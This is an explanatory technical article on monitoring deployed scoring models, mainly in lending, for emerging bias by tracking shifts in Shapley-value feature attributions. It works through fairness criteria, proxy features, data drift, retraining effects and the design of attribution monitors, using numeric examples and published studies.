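# Using shifts in feature attributions to detect emerging bias in deployed models

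## Background: feature attributions, protected groups and fairness criteria

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature moved one of a model's predictions away from a baseline prediction. People mostly use attributions to explain single decisions, such as why a bank's model gave an applicant a low score. Some researchers have proposed also monitoring deployed models for attribution shifts, which are changes over time in the distribution of a model's feature attributions. They hope this will help them detect early if a model starts to disadvantage a group such as women or a racial minority.

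Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants on their income, years in their current job, late payments and postcode. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Before release, its analysts run the model on past applications, compare the results for men and women, and find no worrying gap, so the lender starts using the model. Their finding holds for the people in the test data, but nobody has checked whether it holds for people who apply a year later.

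US credit rules already require some lenders to recheck their scoring systems, though not for bias. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a scoring system to use an applicant's age only if it meets certain conditions, including periodic revalidation. A lender can, for example, calculate the delinquency rate in each score band, or check whether recent applicants still resemble the population on which it validated the system. Both checks concern predictive power and don't compare protected groups.

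### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution method takes a model and one input and returns a list of numbers, one per feature, that divide up the credit or blame for the prediction. This requires choosing what to compare the prediction with and what it means for a feature to be "absent". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods and conclude that all of them rely on such assumptions. For monitoring, the most important assumption is the choice of background sample, the reference data that supply both the baseline prediction and the values of absent features.

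Most monitoring work uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. The idea is to add the features one at a time, note how far each one moves the prediction when it arrives, and average over all the orders in which they could arrive. For a model with a set $N$ of $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

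Here $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the background sample. The term in brackets is the change in $v$ when feature $j$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

For example, a model might score applicants on two yes-or-no features, whether they have a steady job and whether they have a clean payment record. It gives a score of 500 to an applicant with neither, 540 with only the job, 520 with only the record, and 620 with both. The background sample contains four past applicants, one of each kind, so the baseline is their mean score, 545. A new applicant has both and scores 620. If we fix this applicant's job status and draw the record from the background sample, the average score is (540 + 620)/2 = 580. If we instead fix the record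 and draw the job status, the average is (520 + 620)/2 = 570.

| Order of arrival | Steady job | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 580 − 545 = 35 | 620 − 580 = 40 |
| Record first | 620 − 570 = 50 | 570 − 545 = 25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 42.5 | 32.5 |

The order matters because the two features add more to the score together than they do separately, and averaging over the orders splits the extra points between them. The attributions also depend on the background sample. If it held only people with neither a job nor a clean record, the baseline would fall to 500, and the same applicant, under the same model, would get 70 points for the job and 50 for the record. Anyone who compares attributions from January with attributions from June therefore has to hold the background sample fixed, or some of the difference will come from the change in sample.

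Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the software commonly used for this, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They also proved that, for a given way of filling in absent features, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: the attributions and the baseline add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. Exact computation quickly becomes slow because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so SHAP usually relies on sampling, a weighted regression, or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

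Linear models need no shortcut. Write the model as $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k x_k$, and let $\mu_k$ be the mean of feature $k$ in the background sample. Then

$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{k\in S}\beta_k x_k+\sum_{k\notin S}\beta_k\mu_k$$

When feature $j$ joins $S$, the term $\beta_j\mu_j$ gives way to $\beta_j x_j$ and nothing else changes. The difference is the same for every $S$, and the weights in the Shapley formula sum to one, so

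$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

The attribution is the coefficient times the distance of the feature's value from its mean. If the model gives 2 points per thousand dollars of income and the background mean is $50,000, an applicant who earns $38,000 gets an income attribution of −24 points. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept as the baseline that goes with this formula. With the terms centred in this way, the baseline has to be the mean prediction, or the sum comes out wrong.)

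The formula also shows that updating the background sample can hide changes in the applicants. If the lender replaced the sample every month with that month's applicants, the average attribution of every feature would be zero every month, even if applicants' average income halved.

### Efficiency

In the hand-worked example the two attributions sum to 75, which is exactly the distance from the baseline of 545 to the score of 620. This holds for Shapley values in general, and the property goes by the name of efficiency:

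$$\sum_{j}\phi_j = f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

The expectation runs over the background sample. Lundberg and Lee call the same property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey call it completeness.

Monitoring methods rely on efficiency because it lets one rebuild every prediction from its attributions, given the baseline. The distribution of predictions therefore cannot change unless the distribution of attributions changes. Attributions can, however, change without affecting predictions. If the income attribution of a typical woman drops by 10 points while her job attribution rises by 10, her score stays the same, and a chart of average scores does not show the change. Efficiency also implies that the difference in average score between men and women equals the sum, over features, of the differences in average attribution.

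Attributions add up only on the scale used to compute them. SHAP's software tutorial, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, uses the log-odds of default, a nonlinear transformation of the probability. Its attributions therefore add up to the log-odds, not to the probability of default or the lender's decision.

### Protected features and proxies

A protected feature is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a decision should not depend. In US credit law, the protected features are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under consumer credit law. Under the CFPB rule, a credit scoring system may not use any of these as a variable except age. A lawful US credit model therefore does not take race as an input, and monitoring cannot track the attribution of a feature that is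 not an input.

Leaving a protected feature out of a model does not remove its influence, because other features carry some of the same information. A permitted feature that carries such information is called a proxy, and postcode is often a proxy for race. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* treats the belief that a model cannot discriminate on a feature it is not given as a kind of folk theory, which is hard to defend even though the feature list makes it easy to check that the feature is absent.

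A short calculation shows why. Suppose a lender trains a model on old ratings by loan officers, who gave everyone in group *a* 60 points and everyone in group *b* 40. The lender deletes the group column and keeps a single feature, postcode. Each group has 500 people. In group *a*, 400 live in the north of the city and 100 in the south; in group *b*, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. The model's best prediction is the average rating in each area, which is 56 in the north and 44 in the south. The average prediction is then 53.6 for group *a* and 46.4 for group *b*, so 7.2 points of the original 20-point gap remain. This remaining gap shows up in the attribution of postcode, which is +6 for a northerner and −6 for a southerner, and averages +3.6 in group *a* and −3.6 in group *b*.

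A stronger proxy preserves more of the gap, and several weak proxies together can match a strong one. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives browsing history as an example. A visit to one website barely helps predict a person's sex, but hundreds of visits together allow a fairly accurate guess. A model without the sex column can then reconstruct it from the remaining features and compute nearly the same function as a model that has it.

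The SHAP tutorial shows the effect in a simulation of 10,000 loan applicants. The training data under-report women's defaults, and sex is not an input. With four features that have almost no correlation with sex, the model cannot reproduce the bias, and men and women get similar scores on average. The tutorial then adds a fifth feature, a "Brand X purchase score" equal to sex plus random noise. This opens a gap between the average scores of men and women, which the attributions assign to the purchase score. The purchase score is measured correctly, but because it is a proxy for sex, it lets the model reproduce the error in the recorded defaults.

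If a model includes the protected feature, how much of this appears in that feature's attribution depends on how the method handles absent features. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes two variants. The interventional variant, which all the calculations above use, fills in an absent feature from the background sample, ignoring the applicant's other values. The conditional variant, which Mougan Navarro calls observational, fills it in from people who resemble the applicant on the features already present.

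Suppose a model has both income and sex as inputs but gives sex a coefficient of zero, with 2 points per thousand dollars of income as before. Average income is $50,000 overall and $45,000 among women. A woman who earns $50,000 gets exactly the average score. The interventional variant gives her zero for income and zero for sex, which accurately reflects the formula. The conditional variant gives her +5 for income and −5 for sex, because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the expected score even though sex has no effect in the formula. Both pairs satisfy efficiency. For the same model and the same applicants, a chart of the attribution to sex could therefore stay at zero under the interventional variant and run well below zero for women under the conditional one.

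Whether a lender must act on a gap that arises through proxies depends partly on the law, which has changed. The same CFPB rule removes the "effects test" from the Bureau's credit regulation. Under that test, a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its disproportionate effect on a protected group. The law firm commentary Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and leaves open whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. Plaintiffs can still bring claims based on disproportionate effect under the federal housing and employment statutes.

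### Four fairness criteria

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on the definition of equal treatment, and the common definitions conflict. Four recur in the literature on monitoring. Let $Y=1$ mean that an applicant repays and $\hat Y=1$ that the lender approves, and let $R$ be the model's score and $G$ the applicant's group. The table shows a model with only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, which are meant as probabilities of repayment. Each group has 100 applicants, and the lender approves those who score 0.8.

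| | Group *a*: repays | Group *a*: defaults | Group *b*: repays | Group *b*: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, approved | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Score 0.2, refused | 8 | 32 | 12 | 48 |

Demographic parity requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision this means equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)$$

The model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group *a* and 40 of 100 in group *b*, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticize this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Even a lender who knew exactly who would repay would fail it wherever repayment rates differ between groups. Here, that lender would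 approve 56 applicants in group *a* and 44 in group *b*.

Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at the people with the good true outcome and asks that the lender approve them at the same rate in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=b)$$

The lender approves 48 of the 56 people in group *a* who would repay (86 percent) and 32 of the 44 in group *b* (73 percent). The model also fails this criterion, and this failure is harder to excuse because it affects people who would have repaid their loans.

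Equalized odds keeps that condition on the true-positive rate and adds the same condition for people who default, whose approval rate is the false-positive rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

The false-positive rates are 12 of 44 (27 percent) and 8 of 56 (14 percent), so the model fails both tests. Credit risk analysts often take default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Classification* warns that this causes much confusion.

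Calibration within groups asks whether a score means what it purports to mean, whoever receives it:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,G=g)=r\quad\text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

Of the people who score 0.8, 48 of 60 in group *a* and 32 of 40 in group *b* repay, which is 80 percent in each group. Of those who score 0.2, 8 of 40 in group *a* and 12 of 60 in group *b* repay, which is 20 percent in each group. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated in both groups.

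So one model, on one set of people, is exactly fair by one standard and unfair by three. The numbers are no trick. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that ties them together. If $p$ is the share of a group with $Y=1$, PPV the share of predicted positives that are correct, and FPR and TPR the false- and true-positive rates, then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

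In the table, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, while $p$ is 0.56 in one and 0.44 in the other, so the two error rates cannot both match. Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent among black defendants and 39 percent among white defendants. Because the tool's high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, this difference made unequal error rates unavoidable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this result, showing that calibration within groups is compatible with balanced errors only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Anyone designing a monitor therefore has to decide which criterion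 it should check, since a change that restores one can violate another.

All four criteria require knowing who belongs to which group. Demographic parity requires nothing more, but the other three also require true outcomes. The table's bottom row lists what refused applicants would have done, which a real lender doesn't know. The lender sees only the outcomes of approved applicants (48, 12, 32 and 8) and knows that it refused 40 people in one group and 60 in the other. It can use these figures to compute approval rates and check calibration among the approved, but it cannot compute either group's true-positive rate, however long it waits. Mougan Navarro mentions one remedy, granting loans to a random set of applicants whatever their scores and seeing who repays, but notes that this has economic and social costs.

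### What changes after release

Two kinds of change can invalidate a fairness check made before release. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. For example, a lender might start to advertise in a new city and receive applications from younger people with lower incomes. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the true outcome. For example, after a recession hits one industry, ten years in the same job might no longer predict repayment as well as it did. A lender can detect covariate shift from applications alone, but Mougan Navarro notes that recognising concept drift depends on outcome data.

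Those data arrive late, because whether an applicant repays becomes clear over the months or years of the loan. On the day of the application, the lender has the inputs, the score and, with a little extra computation, the attributions. The proposal examined here is to record the attributions as the model makes its predictions, compare them with those from the time of release, and treat a change in the attributions of protected features or their proxies as an early sign of bias, before repayment outcomes are known. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, go further and define equal treatment as independence between the attributions and group membership.

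Attributions are appealing partly because they directly describe how a model uses its features, which the older criteria leave out. Hardt and colleagues call their own criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on decisions, outcomes and groups. However, an attribution is computed only from the model, the application and the background sample, so it can't reveal anything about bias that isn't already present in those three inputs.

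## How bias develops after deployment and what trace it leaves in attributions

Gaps between groups do change after release, as a large study of surgery shows in detail. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three risk models through 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the predictions every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. The models did not take race or ethnicity as an input, so there was no attribution to race to monitor.

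Some gaps between women and men existed from the start. Women had fewer complications, and accuracy was 9.0 to 12.5 percentage points higher for them, depending on the complication. But the models caught a smaller share of women's complications than men's, by 14 points for readmission and 18 points for pneumonia. Davis and colleagues mainly studied how such gaps changed over the next ten years, both in the original models and in versions that they recalibrated whenever predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable. They recalibrated twice for mortality, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

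| Gap | Original model | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and white patients | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its initial size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
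| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

The calibration gap between men and women for pneumonia narrowed because predictions for men got worse while those for women did not change. Updating the model then helped men more than women, which restored the gap. Davis and colleagues think this is because men had ten times as many operations, so their data dominate any update that aims to improve predictions for everyone.

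The article's text gives only the direction and statistical significance of these drifts; their size appears only in graphs. The article presents the work as exploratory. It reports many tests without correcting for their number, although it uses a stricter threshold than usual (P < 0.01). The models were built for the study on the pattern of a widely used surgical risk calculator, so the results don't show that the calculator itself became biased. They do show that a fairness check at release can go out of date, and that routine updating is not a reliable remedy.

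### Why the attributions of a fixed model depend only on the inputs

Whether attributions could have given early warning of such drifts depends on what caused them. Write the attributions for an application $x$, under a model $f$ and a background sample $D$, as

$$\phi=\Phi(x;\,f,\,D)$$

If the lender keeps the method, the model and the background sample fixed, $\Phi$ becomes a fixed rule that turns each application into a list of numbers. Let $C$ be any set of possible attributions, such as all those with a postcode attribution below −0.4, and let $\Phi^{-1}(C)$ be the applications that produce them. If applications have the same distribution in June as in January, then

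$$P(\Phi(X_{\text{June}})\in C)=P(X_{\text{June}}\in\Phi^{-1}(C))=P(X_{\text{Jan}}\in\Phi^{-1}(C))=P(\Phi(X_{\text{Jan}})\in C)$$

The attributions therefore have the same distribution in both months. Put the other way round, an attribution shift in a fixed model implies covariate shift. The same argument works within a single group, if we read $X$ as the applications from that group. (It assumes exact attributions. Software that estimates them by random sampling adds some variation of its own.)

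This argument does not involve the true outcome $Y$. Pure concept drift changes how $Y$ depends on $X$ but not the distribution of $X$, so it has no effect on the attributions of a fixed model, no matter how large the drift is or which group it affects.

Covariate shift doesn't always produce an attribution shift. Mougan Navarro trained a model on data in which one of three features was irrelevant to the outcome, then shifted that feature by one standard deviation. The input distribution changed, but a statistical test found no change in the attributions. This makes attributions useful for monitoring, because they filter out input changes that make no difference to the model.

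Attributions can also reveal changes that checking each feature separately would miss. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the product of two independent features, then drew new data in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Each feature kept its old distribution, and tests on 50,000 samples found no difference in either feature, but the same tests found an overwhelming difference in the attributions.

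### A changed applicant population

A small lending model makes it possible to follow each route to bias in numbers. Its score is

$$\text{score}=0.5\times\text{income}+0.3\times\text{repayment history}-0.4\times\text{postcode risk}$$

The lender measures each feature in standard deviations from its average at release, when all three features have mean 0 in both groups. The background sample also dates from release, so a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the applicant's value for that feature. Group B makes up 10 percent of applicants and group A the rest. The lender approves everyone with a score above 0, which at release is half of each group.

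Now the lender advertises in a new part of the city, and the group B applicants who respond come from postcodes with higher recorded risk. Group B's mean postcode risk rises to 1, and nothing else changes. (The approval rates below assume that the features are independent and follow a bell curve.)

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean postcode risk | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean postcode attribution | 0 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
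| Approval rate | 50% | 29% | 48% |

Attributions charted separately for group B show a large drop. The average for all applicants moves by only −0.04, because the overall change is the sum of each group's change multiplied by its share of applicants. If the group made up 2 percent of applicants, the same drop would move the overall average by −0.008, so overall averages are less useful for detecting changes in smaller groups.

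The drop in group B's attributions reflects a real gap in approval rates, which violates demographic parity. The lender can't tell from the drop whether the lower scores are mistaken. If people from these postcodes do default more often, the model may be as accurate as before.

Performance can also change abruptly when an organisation uses a model on new people. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff screened about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, and the number rose to 136, though it stayed at about 22 among the original kind of patient. A demographic group that arrives mainly through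 such an extension would get much less reliable predictions than everyone else, although these figures do not compare demographic groups.

Sometimes only the mix of groups changes, which the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls demographic shift. If group B grew from 10 to 20 percent of the lender's applicants, the overall postcode attribution would go from −0.04 to −0.08 even though the distribution within each group stayed the same. Someone looking only at the overall average could therefore conclude that treatment is getting worse when neither group's treatment has changed.

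A third possibility is that the share of people with the good outcome changes within one group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case in which repayers in each group look the same as before, and so do defaulters, but their proportions change. With $\pi$ for the share of a group that repays, its approval rate is

$$P(\hat Y=1)=\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

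For group *b* in the earlier table of four fairness criteria, the true-positive rate was 73 percent, the false-positive rate 14 percent and the repayment share 44 percent. If a local recession cut that share to 30 percent, the lender would approve 32 of every 100 applicants from the group instead of 40. The group's attributions would also shift, since fewer of its applicants would have the features typical of people who repay. But the true- and false-positive rates would not change, and Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model satisfying equalized odds before such a change still satisfies it afterwards. Attributions in a protected group can therefore shift without any change in the error rates that equalized odds compares.

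A lender's decisions can also change its applicants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that such feedback loops can perpetuate unfairness even when the model never changes. Refused applicants have fewer chances to build a repayment record, so they may have a weaker one if they apply again. In the lending example, this would gradually lower the attribution for repayment history in the group with more refusals.

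### A proxy that tracks group membership more closely

A feature can become a better proxy without changing its overall distribution. For example, if rents rise in the low-risk postcodes, group B applicants may move out and group A applicants may move in. If group B's mean postcode risk rises to 1 and group A's falls to −1/9, the mean for all applicants stays at 0. The mean postcode attribution becomes −0.4 in group B and about +0.04 in group A, but the overall average does not change.

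A more sensitive test on the pooled data would not necessarily help either. If the only change is that applicants from the two groups have exchanged addresses, and the groups are alike in income and repayment history, the lender receives the same mix of applications as at release and, by the argument above, the same mix of attributions. Detecting the change requires knowing or estimating each applicant's group. With that information, the attributions point to postcode as the feature through which the gap in scores opened.

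### A data fault that hits one group

Davis, Walsh and Matheny mention that changes to information systems, such as a revised data standard, can introduce technical errors into a model's inputs. These errors may affect some groups more than others. In the lending case, an upgrade might lose the repayment history of half of group B because their previous bank stores records in another format.

The trace depends on what value the software enters when repayment history is missing. If it enters −2, as it would for a very poor history, group B's mean attribution for repayment history drops to −0.3. The drop appears in the right feature, but it would look the same if half the group really had begun to miss payments, so someone still has to inspect the records.

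If the software fills the gap with the average, 0, the group's mean attribution stays at 0. But an applicant with an excellent history of +2 loses 0.6 points, and one with a poor history gains the same amount. The attributions cluster closer to zero, which a chart of averages does not show.

A fault that occurs after the model produces its score leaves no trace in the attributions. If a branch that serves mostly group B applies the wrong cut-off, its applicants get the wrong decisions even though their scores and attributions are correct.

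### Concept drift

We can illustrate concept drift with the month in which group B's mean postcode risk has risen to 1. For simplicity, we assume that the score is perfect, so everyone above 0 repays and everyone below 0 defaults. The lender approves exactly the 29 percent of group B who would repay. Then a new rail line makes jobs easier to reach from group B's neighbourhoods. Postcode stops predicting default in group B, while income and repayment history predict it as before.

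An applicant from group B has an income of 0.4, a repayment history of 0.4 and a postcode risk of 1. The attributions are +0.20, +0.12 and −0.40, which add up to a score of −0.08, so the lender refuses the loan. Before the rail line opened, refusing was correct. Afterwards, the applicant would have repaid, but the application, the score and all three attributions are the same.

Half of group B's applicants would now repay. The lender still approves only 29 percent of the group and refuses about 47 percent of those who would repay, while in group A it refuses no applicants who would repay. The gap in equal opportunity has grown from 0 to about 47 points, but group B's mean postcode attribution is still −0.4.

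Other common checks would do little better here. The lender's overall error rate is only 2.6 percent because group B is small. *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift* (2024), which defines this kind of one-sided change, warns that fairness can decline while a model's overall error stays fairly stable. Repayment records could even mislead the lender. They would show that about 7 percent of approved group B applicants now default, which looks like a reason to be stricter, but they would contain nothing about the people it wrongly refused.

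In Cook County, Illinois, the fairness of property tax changed while the outputs, the assessed home values, stayed the same. An assessor values each home, and the county keeps that value for several years while market prices move. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured how far the county over-assessed cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessed value to price was about 0.46 percent lower for a home that sold for 1 percent more. Prices then rose much faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones, which reduced the figure to 0.38 percent before the county changed any assessment. This drift happened to make the tax fairer, but attributions for the 2017 values would also have stayed the same if prices had moved the other way and made it less fair.

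Inputs and outcomes often change together, so a drop in performance can be wrongly blamed on the inputs. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that US veterans' hospitals use to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million people a year. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, 19 inputs shifted markedly, mostly in the first year of the pandemic. The share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, and the number of false positives rose by an estimated 18,288.

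The shifts in the inputs would probably have set off an attribution monitor. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the shifted inputs, performance declined just as much. Their figures suggest that it declined because the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of patients. The score flags the top tenth of patients every year, and in both years it caught about 48 percent of those who had the outcome, so more of the flags were false. The study analyses patients as a whole and does not show whether the extra false positives fell more heavily on one group.

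### Retraining

Retraining replaces $f$, so attributions can change while the applicants stay the same. Mougan Navarro gives an example of two linear models with two features each, where the second model swaps the first one's coefficients. When both features have the same distribution, the distributions of the inputs and predictions do not change, but the attributions of the two features are swapped. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) illustrates the same effect on artificial data with a model that keeps learning as data arrive. The model's average attributions change drastically after concept drift.

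Concept drift can therefore show up in attributions once a model has learned from it. But by then the lender already has the outcome data the model learned from, and could use it to compare error rates directly.

The new attributions may also understate the problem. Suppose the lender somehow learns how every applicant in the rail line example would have repaid, and refits the formula to all of them by least squares, treating repayment as a continuous variable. Postcode still has its old effect in group A, which supplies 90 percent of the data, so the postcode coefficient moves only from −0.40 to −0.33. Group B's mean postcode attribution improves to −0.33, which looks like progress, but an accurate model of group B would make it 0, so most of the unwarranted penalty remains.

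Recalibration is a milder kind of update, and it can leave no trace at all. Some of the updates that Davis and colleagues considered for the surgical models add a constant to the prediction or rescale it. If the new score is $a+b\,f(x)$, the constant $a$ cancels out of every difference in the Shapley formula, and each attribution becomes

$$\phi_j^{\text{new}}=b\,\phi_j$$

A lender that subtracts 0.2 from every score refuses more people, and possibly many more from one group than from the other, without changing a single attribution. (This holds when the lender computes attributions on the scale on which it makes the correction.)

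The retraining method can also affect whether gaps between groups widen or narrow. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) predicted weeks with severe high blood sugar among 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. They compared a model that was never updated with models retrained on all past data, on a random subset, or on the latest batch only. They report that using only the latest batch consistently increased disparities, but their results table is more mixed. The average gap in true-positive rates between the sexes was 0.21 without retraining, 0.16 with all past data and 0.13 with the latest batch, the smallest of the four. Between older and younger children, the latest batch gave the largest gap, at 0.17, and all past data the smallest, at 0.12. Given such results, a lender could not assume that an update that narrows one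 gap between protected groups will narrow another.

Attributions are hardest to interpret when the model and the applicants change at the same time. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained a credit model every year on lending data from 2015 to 2024 that included a simulated recession. Income and employment became more influential in the downturn, and the gap in true-positive rates between racial groups varied between about 0.01 and 0.08. But each year's attributions came from a new model and that year's applicants, so we can't tell which of the two changed the feature rankings.

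If a lender runs the old and new models on the same stored applications, with the same background sample, any difference in attributions comes from the model. How a change shows up depends on which applications the lender uses. In the rail line example, applications from the time of release would show no change in group B's mean postcode attribution, because the group's mean postcode risk was 0 then, and any coefficient times 0 is 0. The new coefficient would show up only in the spread of the attributions, or in the mean for more recent applicants.

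## Tracking the attribution of protected and proxy features over time

The simplest attribution monitor tracks each feature separately. A lender, for example, picks the features it is worried about, records how much each one affected people's scores when the model was released, and checks regularly whether those amounts have changed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have offered this as a service, mainly to catch falling accuracy. Their alarms can miss changes that matter for bias.

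### Setting up the monitor

The lender first chooses a reference window, a period whose applications serve as the standard of comparison. For each application $i$ in that window and each feature $j$, it computes the attribution $\phi_{ij}$. It then averages over all $n$ applications, either keeping the signs of the attributions or ignoring them:

$$M_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\phi_{ij}\qquad\qquad A_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|\phi_{ij}|$$

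The signed mean $M_j$ gives the direction in which a feature pushes scores on average. The mean absolute attribution $A_j$ gives the size of the push, whichever way it goes. The lender repeats the calculation on live applications, perhaps every week, with the same model and background sample. If either average has moved by more than a set amount, the software sends an alert. (The right amount depends on how much the averages fluctuate by chance.)

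The lending model from the previous section shows why a lender needs both averages. Its coefficients are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for repayment history and −0.4 for postcode risk. The table gives group B's averages before and after each of three changes, again assuming normal distributions.

| Change in group B | Feature | Signed mean | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean postcode risk rises by 1 | Postcode | 0 → −0.40 | 0.32 → 0.47 |
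| Mean postcode risk falls by 1 | Postcode | 0 → +0.40 | 0.32 → 0.47 |
| Software replaces half of the repayment histories with the average | Repayment history | 0 → 0 | 0.24 → 0.12 |

The mean absolute attribution changes by the same amount whether the postcode shift hurts or helps group B. In the last row, the points that some applicants lose and others gain cancel out in the signed mean, but the mean absolute attribution halves. The lender also has to average each group separately, because a small group's changes barely change the overall averages.

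The choice of reference window affects which changes the monitor can detect. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes "skew", a departure from the training data, from "drift", a change relative to earlier live data. Comparing each month with the previous one is convenient but misses slow changes. If group B's mean postcode attribution falls by 0.03 every month, each comparison shows a drop of only 0.03, even though the total after a year is 0.36. Comparing each month with a fixed reference window would show the full drop.

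Training data are not always a good fixed reference for a lender, though. They usually include only people whose repayment the lender observed, not those it refused, so live applicants' attributions may differ from those in the training data from the first day. Using the first weeks of live data as the reference avoids this problem. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* supports both fixed and moving windows and advises users to keep the reference period from overlapping with the period being checked. For example, a check on January 31 could compare the last seven days with the 24 days before them.

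An alert is only the start of an investigation. Google Cloud lists several common causes of attribution changes, including new data sources, changes in how data is logged, a different mix of users, and updates to another model that supplies a feature. For instance, if a lender buys its postcode risk figures from a vendor, their attribution could jump because the vendor revised its formula. The lender would then have to find out whether the new figures are more or less accurate, and for whom.

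### Choosing which proxies to watch

When the model doesn't use the protected feature, the lender has to decide which of the other features to watch. To do this systematically, it can train a second model to predict applicants' group from the lending model's inputs, using a sample of applicants whose group is known. Inputs that improve this second model's predictions are candidate proxies. In the earlier example of a city split into north and south, postcode alone would identify the right group four times out of five.

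The second model should use all the inputs together, since weak proxies can be strong in combination. Removing inputs one at a time to test them can mislead. If postcode and local house prices carry much the same information, removing either one hardly reduces accuracy, so both look harmless. An analyst can avoid this by removing related inputs together.

A feature that predicts the group doesn't necessarily cause a gap in scores, because the lending model may not use it. Mougan and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated people and three features, one of which is correlated with group membership. In one version of the simulation, the outcome depends only on the other two features, so the proxy doesn't help the trained model predict it. A test that predicts the group from the inputs still raises an alarm, while a test on the attributions does not.

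The most urgent features to track are those that both predict group membership and have sizeable attributions. A strong proxy that the model barely uses is also worth tracking, since the next retraining could give it a larger role. Google Cloud advises users to track the most important features, because large changes in those usually mean large changes in predictions. That is sensible advice for monitoring accuracy, but when monitoring for bias, it could leave out a proxy whose attribution starts small.

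Because proxies can strengthen or weaken over time, the lender also has to repeat the exercise with recent data on group membership.

### Summing related features

Proxies often come in clusters. A lender might have five columns that describe where an applicant lives. Suppose it sends an alert when a group's mean attribution for any feature moves by 0.10, and each of the five falls by 0.08 for group B. No alert goes out, although together the five columns now lower the group's average score by 0.40 points more than before.

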